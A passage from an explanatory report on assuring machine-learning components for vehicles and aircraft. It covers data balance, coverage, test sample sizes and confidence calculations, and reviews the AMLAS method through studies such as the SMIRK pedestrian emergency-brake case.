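"Balanced" can mean equal numbers in each class, equal numbers in each subgroup, or the frequencies that the system will meet in use. Suppose that 10% of a car's images contain a pedestrian and that 3% of those pedestrians are children. A team collecting 10,000 images, with at most one pedestrian in each, would need:

| Target | No pedestrian | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
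| Frequencies met in use | 9,000 | 970 | 30 |
| Equal classes | 5,000 | 4,850 | 150 |
| Equal classes and equal age groups | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

No single data set can meet all three targets, and the choice of data set affects the test result. If a detector misses 5% of adults and 25% of children, its overall miss rate is 5.6% when the two groups appear in the proportions met in use, and 15% when they are equally represented. The first figure is the right one for a failure budget, but it does not show that the detector misses children five times as often as adults. Engineers can get both the group rates and the overall rate from one test by measuring each group separately and then weighting the results by how common each group is in use.

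In training, balance also affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images from the road contain a stop sign. Eighty of the signs are clear, and 20 appear only as a blurred red shape. The same kind of shape appears in 99 of the 9,900 images without a sign. A detector that learned these proportions perfectly would give the shape a probability of

20 / (20 + 99) = 17%

of being a stop sign. If it reports anything above 50%, it finds the 80 clear signs and raises no false alarms.

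Now suppose the developers rebalance the training data to 5,000 images with a sign and 5,000 without. The blurred shape appears in 1,000 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the probability that it is a sign rises to 95%. On the road, the detector now finds all 100 signs but also raises 99 false alarms. About half of its reports are wrong, whereas only 1% would be wrong in a balanced test. Its false-alarm rate on images without a sign has risen from zero to 1%, which violates SR2, the requirement to keep that rate below 1%.

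Requiring balanced training data shifts the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The developers can undo this by raising the reporting threshold from 50% to 99%, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities. Whether they should depends on how harmful a missed sign is compared with a needless stop. Engineers should therefore set the threshold after training, checking it against the requirements for both misses and false alarms.

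### The merged wildlife signs

Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Britain. Their data had too few images of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merged these signs into one class with enough images. They also discarded some of the many speed-limit signs.

The merged class meets the required count, but a model trained on it cannot distinguish those signs. This is harmless if the car responds to all of them the same way. If it should brake earlier for one animal than for another, the developers have removed information the car needs and in effect changed an ML safety requirement, which is a decision for stage 2 of AMLAS.

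The merger does not satisfy the requirement as written either, because each wildlife sign in the Highway Code still has fewer images than the other signs. A class of 200 images could contain 190 of one sign and 10 of another, and the model might often miss the second sign with little effect on the result for the class. Discarding images of speed-limit signs might also make the model worse at telling one limit from another.

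The stop-sign requirements do not call for equal numbers of examples for each sign, so a team could set a separate minimum for each one according to how hard it is to recognise and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### The kidney-injury model

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It trained the model on data from patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 93.6% of whom were male. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have required gender balance in the data, because hospitals would use the model for women too.

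Later work suggests that such a requirement would have solved only part of the problem. University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes a study in which Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt parts of the model and trained it on 278,813 hospital stays by veterans. The rebuilt model performed worse for women than for men, both among veterans and in 165,359 stays at the university's hospital. The researchers then used the university's more balanced data to extend the model from 160 decision trees to 170. This improved results and narrowed the gap between the sexes at the university, but widened the gap among veterans.

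Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports that, for the most severe stage of injury, the AUC among veterans was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women before the update, and 0.83 and 0.69 after it. The gap persisted when the researchers compared similar women from the two health systems, so they suspect differences in how the veterans' hospitals treat men and women, which a model could not learn from more records of women treated elsewhere.

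The rebuilt model differs from DeepMind's, which was a recurrent neural network according to *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*. Other kidney models show that a gap between the sexes is not inevitable. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* found no problem transferring models between men and women in intensive care after correcting for how common the injury was in each group. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes. Neither result shows that the gap among veterans has closed.

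### Pedestrians by skin tone and age

Studies of pedestrian detectors also raise the question of whether a difference between groups comes from the balance of the data. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors on American street scenes. When a predicted box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 0.75, average precision was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. When the required overlap was 0.5, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around people with darker skin.

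The test images included only 100 people with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculate that their estimate for this group could be wrong by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin. They point out that the gap recurred across models and training settings, but all eight detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so the recurrence is weaker support than it seems.

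People with lighter skin outnumbered people with darker skin by about 3.5 to 1 in the training data. An attempted correction tripled the weight of errors on people with darker skin. This raised average precision at the strict overlap threshold from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for people with lighter skin. The gap only narrowed from 6.3 points to 5.1.

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that on average they missed 30.15% of pedestrians with lighter skin and 29.71% of those with darker skin, a difference that was not significant. This does not contradict the earlier study, because Li and colleagues used only the looser overlap threshold of 0.5, and the earlier gap also almost vanished at that threshold. The result is not an independent replication either, because their 2,724 and 789 skin-tone labels match the numbers in the training set that Wilson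 and colleagues had labelled.

The difference by age was much larger. The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight, still missed 26.06% of children, about five times its 5.24% miss rate for adults. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse results for children.

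Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained the gap in miss rates between children and adults by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults from the test data. The gap remained, which was almost inevitable because removing adults at random does not change the share of adults that a detector misses. They would have had to train detectors on more images of children to find out whether a shortage of children in the training data caused the gap.

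They suggest size as a likely cause, since children are smaller in the image. If so, adding close-up images of children would improve the balance without fixing the problem. Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image would help separate the effect of size from other causes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) applies this kind of control to differences by pose and occlusion.

Splitting test data by both age and weather can leave groups too small to reveal a difference reliably. Li and colleagues report that three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians had no significant age gap in rain, and conclude that rain may reduce bias. But the average gap was slightly larger in rain (21.57 points) than in dry weather (21.28). Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test had only 20 of them. The gap probably lost significance in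 rain because there were too few children.

### From coverage to safety

The main criticism of coverage and balance requirements is that no accepted result converts them into a level of safety. Suppose two data sets for the stop-sign detector each cover 165 of the 183 pairs, or 90%. One lacks pairs that the car will almost never encounter, while the other lacks dense fog in the dark, which the car may encounter every winter. The second data set carries more risk despite having the same coverage. Nor can the coverage figure be used in a calculation such as Pai's, which needs the probability of a miss.

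One reply is that a gap in coverage shows that evidence is missing, even though high coverage does not establish that a model is safe. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) supports using coverage to find such gaps. In a set of criminal records, a classifier that did acceptably on a random test could do badly on minority groups, and adding data for the missing attribute combinations improved its results for those groups. The paper notes that covering every combination may be infeasible and offers an algorithm for choosing what to collect next.

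There is no accepted link between data coverage and safety, for either development or verification data. Defenders can also reply that the safety evidence comes from testing the model, so the development data need only be good enough to produce a model that passes. But that argument still depends on the coverage of the verification data.

Developers can test whether covering pairs of conditions is enough for their own model. For example, they could remove every image of a half-hidden sign in dense fog and low light from the training data, while keeping images of each pair of those conditions, then retrain the detector and test it on the removed images. If it missed no more signs than a detector trained on all the data, that would be evidence that pairs suffice for that combination. If it missed many more, the developers would have to cover triples, at least for those features. The result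 would apply only to that detector and those conditions, and the developers would have to repeat the experiment after a major change to either.

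## How much test data a requirement needs

A test set with one image of every combination of conditions covers them all, but it gives almost no information about miss rates. A detector that finds the one sign photographed in dense fog at dusk might miss 1% of such signs or 40%. The number of images engineers need depends on the miss-rate threshold, the confidence they want and the number of misses they will accept in the test.

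### Testing without a miss

Suppose a detector must find at least 95% of signs. If its true miss rate is 5%, the probability that it finds the sign in all of n independent images is 0.95ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a detector this poor, or worse, has at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of signs requires 59 test images without a miss. The 95% confidence means that an inadequate detector has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. For small miss rates, the number of images needed at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the largest miss rate allowed.

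Testing the stop-sign detector this way in each of its 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images. Requiring 59 images for every pair of conditions would take far fewer, though at least 16 × 59 = 944, but could miss failures that occur only when three conditions are present together.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. One with a miss rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 images. Even a detector that missed 1 sign in 1,000 would fail in about 99 of the 1,728 combinations. Engineers can allow a few misses if they test more images:

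| Misses allowed | Images per combination | Images for 1,728 combinations | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes in one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 101,952 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 160,704 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 214,272 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 359,424 | 98% |

They have to choose the row before the test. If they start with 59 images and, after a single miss, add 34 more and switch to the second row, a detector with a 5% miss rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they repeat the 59-image test with new images until the detector passes, it has a 39% chance of passing within ten attempts.

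### Pai's 26,393 samples

Pai calculates a sample size for the runway-sign network, which may miss at most 10% of signs in tests and 12.4% in service. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one. For a tolerance ε and n independent samples,

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If δ is the largest acceptable value of this probability, then

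n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000. This requires 7.601 / 0.000288 samples, which rounds up to 26,393.

The tolerance affects the number of test samples more than the confidence does. Using the whole gap of 0.024 would cut the number to about 6,600, while raising δ to 5% would only cut it to 12,809. The safety objective, which allows 1 failure in 1,000 flight hours, does not determine δ, because δ is the risk that the test is misleading rather than the risk that the aircraft misses a sign. Pai nevertheless chose δ to match the objective's order of magnitude.

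The result is pessimistic, as Pai acknowledges. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any miss rate, including 50%, where test results vary most. At a miss rate of 10%, results vary less, and the normal approximation that Pai suggests as an alternative gives about 6,770 samples for the same ε and δ.

Even that is more than the requirement needs, because the engineers only have to show that the true miss rate is at most 0.124. If the measured rate is 0.1 or lower, about 1,800 independent images are enough to show this with a 1 in 1,000 risk of error. However, a network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 would pass this test only about half the time, so developers would have to aim for a lower rate.

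The inequality also assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the samples. Pai suggests using the same procedure to size the training set, but training fits the model to those images, so the assumption fails. The assumption also fails if developers test 100 candidate models on one set of images and pick the best. For the inequality to cover all 100 models, they would have to replace 2/δ with 200/δ in the formula, which raises the number of samples to 42,383.

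### Why video frames count for less

A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 59 frames in about two seconds. If all of them show the same stop sign, they are evidence about only one sign on one approach, so detecting the sign in all 59 does not establish a recall of 95%.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between misses in any two images of the same approach, m images are worth about

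m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 12 images that the aircraft takes of each sign, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Independent images that 12 images are worth | Approaches needed for 26,393 independent images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 14,300 |
| 1 | 1 | 26,393 |

A faster camera hardly helps, because any number of frames from one approach gives at most as much information about the miss rate as 1/ρ independent images, where ρ is the correlation between misses in those frames. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two images. Engineers can estimate ρ from how much the miss rate varies between approaches, but only if they record which approach each image came from.

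A simpler solution is to write the sampling rule into the data requirement. For the stop-sign detector, it could specify at least 59 different signs in heavy fog, with one image of each, chosen at random from the frames taken within 80 metres. The signs need to differ because a second drive past the same faded sign will probably produce the same miss.

### Hidden and difficult verification data

AMLAS keeps the verification data hidden from the developers to prevent what Paterson and colleagues call data leakage, in which information about the test images influences the model. Leakage can happen even if nobody trains on the images. If developers receive a list of failures after each verification run and adjust the model in response, they select models that suit those images. After several rounds, the verification set has become a second internal test set, and the team needs new images for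 an independent check.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add verification images at the extremes of each range of conditions, and images of combinations of conditions that have caused trouble for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. They do this because random sampling finds rare failures slowly. If 1 approach in 1,000 has a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, a random sample of 5,000 approaches would contain about five of them, too few to measure the miss rate in those conditions.

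The drawback is that the overall miss rate on such a set does not estimate the miss rate in use. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in ordinary conditions and 30% in difficult ones, and that 2% of the signs a car meets are in difficult conditions. Its miss rate in use is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.56%.

The detector would miss 16% on a verification set where half the images are difficult, so it would fail a 5% limit there even though it meets that limit in use. A team that saw only the 16% might reject a good detector, or excuse a bad one because they thought the test was unusually hard.

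### From the test set to the road

The simplest way to extrapolate is to weight each condition's miss rate by how common the condition is, as above, but the estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If difficult conditions make up 5% of use instead of 2%, the overall miss rate rises from 2.56% to 3.4%.

The images within each condition must also be typical of it. If testers chose foggy images because an earlier model had failed on them, the 30% would be too high for ordinary fog, and no weighting could correct it. A team can avoid this by keeping two verification sets, a random sample to estimate rates and a deliberately difficult set to find weaknesses.

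In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024), Sahu and Carlan consider it difficult to extrapolate from test data to a whole operating domain. They instead offer a way to find a model's weaknesses by searching for hard cases. Testers look for a gap in the data, add images to fill it and check whether the model's performance drops, which would reveal a weakness.

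The researchers tried this on a stop-sign classifier and a model that marks railway tracks in images. The classifier missed 3.33% of signs in the original test images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. The railway model's original images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but fog was not one of the labels. When they added artificial fog, the average overlap between the areas the model marked and the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

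These results show which conditions to investigate, but they do not give a failure rate in use. If artificial snow imitates real snow well, the stop-sign classifier's failure rate would exceed a 5% limit once more than 5.7% of the signs it processed were in snow. Sahu and Carlan do not estimate how many signs would be in snow.

They also added a monitor that rejects images unlike those the network was trained on. The classifier then missed 7.9% of the remaining signs in snow. But they do not report how many images the monitor rejected, and a car still has to respond safely to a sign in a rejected image.

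Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply weighting on a much finer scale. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (error rate in cell i).

They estimate the shares from operational data, which need no labels for this purpose, and estimate the error rates by testing many slightly altered inputs in each cell. They warn that training data often don't reflect the shares, because developers deliberately balance the classes.

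In Dong and colleagues' demonstration, a classifier labels points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate its failure probability at 0.49%, although it got 1.80% of the test points wrong. If the data are representative of actual use, as they assume, both figures estimate the same quantity, so the difference needs an explanation.

One likely cause of the difference is how the paper treats cells that contain no data. It takes the classifier's majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions. In a safety case, the direct test result should take priority until someone has explained the difference.

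The 97.5% upper limit of 0.004899 published by Dong and colleagues also looks too low. They report a mean of 0.004891 and a variance of 0.000004. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, which gives 0.0088. The published limit is correct only if the figure listed as the variance is the standard deviation.

For images, there are far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the shares from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. The open problems they list include learning the shares from sparse data and finding the correct label for each cell.

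### Stating how sure the result is

A measured recall of 98% could come from 49 detections in 50 images or from 49,000 in 50,000. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) records the difference using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1.

Their example is a classifier that must recognise construction-site signs so that a car can hand control back to its driver. It recognised 470 of 480 signs, which gives

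belief = 470/482 = 0.975, disbelief = 10/482 = 0.021, uncertainty = 2/482 = 0.004.

The 2 represents the lack of evidence before the test, and it matters less as the number of images grows. The opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true recall. Herd and Burton report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% from this distribution, but recalculating it gives 96.2% to 98.9%. The published limits match a 99% interval.

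They then discount this opinion for two further doubts, calibration (how well the model's confidence scores match its actual success) and data coverage. Discounting for calibration makes the 480 images count for only about 230 and lowers the bottom of the interval to 94%, which they recommend as the highest recall to assume. If the data covered 99% of the required combinations, the bottom of the interval would fall to 91%, and with 90% coverage, to 70%.

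The reason for the calibration discount is weak. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias the recall, but the ten misses in the test already include those misclassifications. The coverage discount addresses a real gap in the evidence, but it depends only on how many combinations are missing, not on how often a car meets them. Herd and Burton call for empirical work on whether their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

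The choice of method can determine whether a model passes. An ordinary binomial calculation for ten misses in 480 independent images easily supports a recall of at least 95%, but the discounted figure of 94% does not. A requirement that states a confidence level should therefore also state how to calculate it.

Both calculations assume independent images. If the 480 images consisted of 30 images of each of 16 signs, and misses on the same sign had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 31 independent images. That is too few to support 95% recall, even if the component missed no signs.

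Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use the same logic to express confidence that a model meets a numerical safety requirement. According to Pai, they suggest that such an evaluation could also help set the target values, but do not explain how. More recent work moves towards estimates that change during use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to update confidence in a safety argument while the system operates, and *CUBICS* (2026) covers performance estimates that account for the current situation.

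### Budgets too small to test

The number of tests rises as the failure budget shrinks. With 95% confidence and no failures, three of the requirements from earlier examples would need:

| Requirement | Largest failure probability | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign detector, one image | 5% | 59 images |
| Runway-sign component, one approach | 2 in 10,000 | 14,978 approaches |
| Perception for lane centring, one hour of driving | 4.7 in a billion | 637 million hours |

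The runway test may be just feasible, since an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight and could record the roughly 15,000 approaches needed in about 7,500 flights. But aircraft would pass the same signs repeatedly, so the approaches would not all be independent. A single failure would raise the number of approaches needed to about 23,700.

The lane-centring test is impossible in practice. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 73 years, and the results would apply only to the model version tested. If developers retrained the model, they would have to show that the earlier driving hours still counted as evidence.

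Engineers can test smaller parts against looser limits and calculate the system's failure probability from the results. For the runway signs, about 1,800 independent images could support the limit on single images. But to get from that limit to 2 failures in 10,000 approaches, engineers still have to make an assumption about how misses cluster. The safety claim depends more on such assumptions as the budget gets smaller.

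For conventional software, engineers sometimes claim very high reliability by combining test results with prior knowledge, such as how the software was built. Dong and colleagues consider such knowledge hard to obtain for learned models. Monitoring in service can add many more hours of evidence than testing before release, but the system exposes people to the risk during those hours.

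## Checking that the requirements are the right ones

Testing can show that a model meets its requirements, but not that meeting them makes a car safe. Suppose a car needs a detector that finds 99% of pedestrians, but engineers require only 95%. A detector that finds 96% will pass, however many images the testers use, and the car will still be unsafe. Verification checks a model against its requirements, and validation checks those requirements against the needs of the system.

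Developers who follow AMLAS validate the ML safety requirements in stage 2, before they collect data or train a model. Paterson and colleagues say this is commonly done by having experts review the requirements or by simulating a system that obeys them.

### What reviewers and simulations can find

Reviewers who read the requirements alongside the hazard analysis and the system descriptions can spot missing conditions, contradictions and meanings that changed from one level to the next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* contains such a change. In its hazard analysis of a delivery vehicle, the risk to the cargo becomes substantial once the vehicle has cumulatively spent about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The resulting requirement limits the time in "an unsafe zone" to 20 steps and drops the word "cumulatively". A vehicle that spent 15 steps in each of three zones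 could therefore be judged compliant, although its total would be 45.

Numerical requirements are harder to review because a reviewer can't tell just by reading whether a miss rate of 7% is low enough. That depends on how the misses cluster, how many images the car uses and how hard it can brake.

Developers can test performance requirements in simulation by replacing the trained model with a program that receives every pedestrian's true position and adds errors deliberately. If the requirements allow the model to miss 7% of pedestrians, the program drops 7% of the detections, shifts the others by the largest permitted distance and passes the result to the braking software. If the simulated car hits people too often, the requirements are too loose. The errors must be as frequent and as large as the requirements allow, because a run with a much better detector would show only that the better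 detector is adequate. Developers should also vary the pattern of misses, scattering them in one run and concentrating them on a few pedestrians in another.

A simulation covers only the scenarios someone has programmed and the physics the simulator models. It can estimate how often a car hits a pedestrian, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable.

### The SMIRK emergency brake

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by a team that did not include its creators, although the creators gave the team a workshop. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians. The research institute RISE and several Swedish companies built it for a driving simulator and published the code, the images and the whole safety case.

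The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the neural network YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. An out-of-distribution check rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a few rules remove impossible results, such as flying pedestrians. If a pedestrian detection remains, the car brakes as hard as it can.

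Under the system safety requirement, SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, treats needless braking as the main hazard, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot undo a sudden stop. The later safety case rates a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless braking but easier for the driver to control.

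Borg and colleagues translate the system requirement into two ML safety requirements. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They then set six performance requirements:

| Label | Requirement | Source or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| PER1 | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% | An example in AMLAS |
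| PER2 | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Inspired by earlier research |
| PER3 | Produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Inspired by earlier research |
| PER4 | In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image | Adapted from the pedestrian-crossing example |
| PER5 | Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | Pedestrian-crossing example |
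| PER6 | Process at least 10 images a second | Faster reactions would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Four robustness requirements extend these to every situation in the operational design domain and to upright pedestrians of any size, appearance and pose. They exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road.

The 80 metres fit the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. But the domain also includes people running towards the car at up to 15 km/h. Together, the car and runner cover 94 metres in four seconds, so the component must also identify the runner between 80 and 94 metres, where there is no numerical limit on its errors.

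### How the team validated the requirements

Borg's team held workshops and a formal inspection of the requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations first read the document individually, each from an assigned perspective, and met two weeks later to compare their findings. The team also used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many faults the reviewers had missed. For example, if one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two have found 25, so they have missed about five. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find.

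The inspection led to the requirements on size and appearance, which shows that reviewers can find missing conditions. It gave much weaker support for the numbers. Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% figure empirically, in a feasibility study and system tests. That is evidence that a model can reach 93%, but not that 93% is enough to protect pedestrians.

Readers also cannot easily judge the reviewers' expertise. The partner companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the information about who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

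### The data specification

Most of SMIRK's 20 data requirements come from the pedestrian-crossing example. Where that example required a "sufficient" range, Borg and colleagues deliberately used more specific wording, such as all distances from 10 to 100 metres. They also added their own requirements, including one for all speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. They could be this specific because the simulator's catalogue contains only eight suitable human figures and five simple shapes.

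Scripts placed each figure in 616 scenarios. In 560 of them the figure crosses the road, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56 it moves along the road. This gives 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, and the team added 100 with shapes. It then divided the figures and shapes among the data sets:

| Data set | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
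| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Across all three sets, 12.5% of the pedestrians are children, 50% men and 37.5% women. The team chose these shares to resemble fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden (12%, 57% and 31%), with more women to reduce bias. But the development data contain no children or construction workers, so the model never learned from either. Keeping new pedestrian figures for verification is a good test of generalisation, although it means the overall shares do not describe the development data.

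One completeness requirement calls for examples of the effects of system failures. The scripts vary only the figure, its movement and its distance, so they do not appear to produce images showing these effects.

### Results and the out-of-distribution check

Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
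|---|---|---|---|
| PER1, pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| PER2, pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| PER3, false positives per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| PER4, sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the PER5 limit. The PER1 results understate the detector's performance because the testers divided by the total number of images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. The complete component found the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contained one.

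The component does not meet PER4 as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements. PER4 allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%, and the result was 2.3%. The detector alone meets PER4 but fails PER3, so neither version meets both.

The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder to reconstruct the part of the image around a detection. A large reconstruction error suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. Within 80 metres, the check cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It added nine misses for each false positive it removed. About half of the original false positives were children whom the detector had found but boxed inaccurately, so braking for them would have been correct.

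The published results by subgroup reveal where the new misses occurred:

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group and analyse their detection by distance. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the performance requirements cover. Within 80 metres, the component detected 99.4% of children.

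The construction worker is the more serious problem. He accounts for 92% of the additional misses, all of which happened within 50 metres. Each of the three figures appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the component missed the worker in about 9% of his images. This exceeds the 7% limit in PER2, but the pooled result of 3.2% does not show this.

A likely cause is that nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The check measures whether an object looks unfamiliar, which the team used as a sign that it is not a pedestrian, so a person in unfamiliar clothes can fail too. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly after the check rejects it, so a single wrong rejection could stop the car from braking for that person at all.

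If the check rejects a pedestrian, the safety case relies on the driver to brake. That is a weak fallback for an emergency brake, which people need most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian.

None of these percentages is a failure rate on real roads. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs in a system as complex as an autonomous car, so measured failure rates are only approximations. SMIRK's scripts give every combination of speed, angle and distance in a group the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs in traffic.

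### Tests of the whole system

The team then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated each with random changes of up to 10%. It selected the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations, aiming to cover every pair of conditions. But six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. The published list contains 21 of the 30.

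SMIRK never braked for a shape. It started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, but it hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a woman started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car hit her at 3.1 m/s. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that braking should start, so a model can meet its requirements even when the car hits a pedestrian at almost full speed.

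That second collision also needs an explanation. If the car had braked from the start as hard as it did in the other collision, it would have slowed to about 11 or 12 m/s before impact. The radar may have reported the woman late. The team's measure of delay would not show this, because it starts at the radar's first report. This was also the only scenario with a pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

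These tests provide little evidence about whether the requirements are strict enough, because they used the real component, which performs much better than most of its limits require. They also did not reveal its weakness with the construction worker, because it braked immediately in all four of his scenarios.

Simulating a component that only just meets the requirements would be more informative. PER4 allows a component to miss one pedestrian in 100 throughout the approach, if all approaches are equally long and it makes no other errors. On the verification data, PER3 allows 158 false positives, all of which could fall in the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, a rate of 2.7%. SMIRK processes 10 images a second and can brake after a single detection, so if errors were independent, it would have a 24% chance of braking needlessly during one second of approaching a harmless object. If engineers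 consider either result unacceptable, they have to tighten the requirements, even though the existing component performs better than the requirements demand.

### What the SMIRK team learned

Developers train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score on a formula called the fitness function. Borg and colleagues warn that this formula encodes safety trade-offs. In YOLOv5, the default formula gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an overlap limit of 0.5, and 90% to its mean over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. Consider two invented models:

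| Model | Average precision at 0.5 | Mean over ten limits | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.728 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.815 |

B, which draws more accurate boxes, scores higher under the default formula. The SMIRK team used only the average precision at 0.5, partly because it is easier to explain, and would therefore select A. A may well be the better choice for an emergency brake, because even a roughly placed box around a pedestrian is a reason to brake. Neither formula includes separate results for children or workers. Developers could add terms for these groups, but the whole team should agree on them, since the choice affects who is protected.

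Testers had to learn that a "false positive" from the model can be a real pedestrian with a badly placed bounding box, so they reserved the term "ghost braking" for needless stops by the car. Simulated data also lack variety in non-pedestrian objects, because nothing appears on the road unless someone scripts it. The model needed images of cylinders before it could distinguish people from simple shapes. How to specify such negative examples in simulated data remains an open question.

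Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS worked well alongside SOTIF, an automotive standard written from the perspective of the whole vehicle. Even their minimal domain led to a large safety case, with 34 documents and other items of evidence.

### Criticisms of AMLAS and replies

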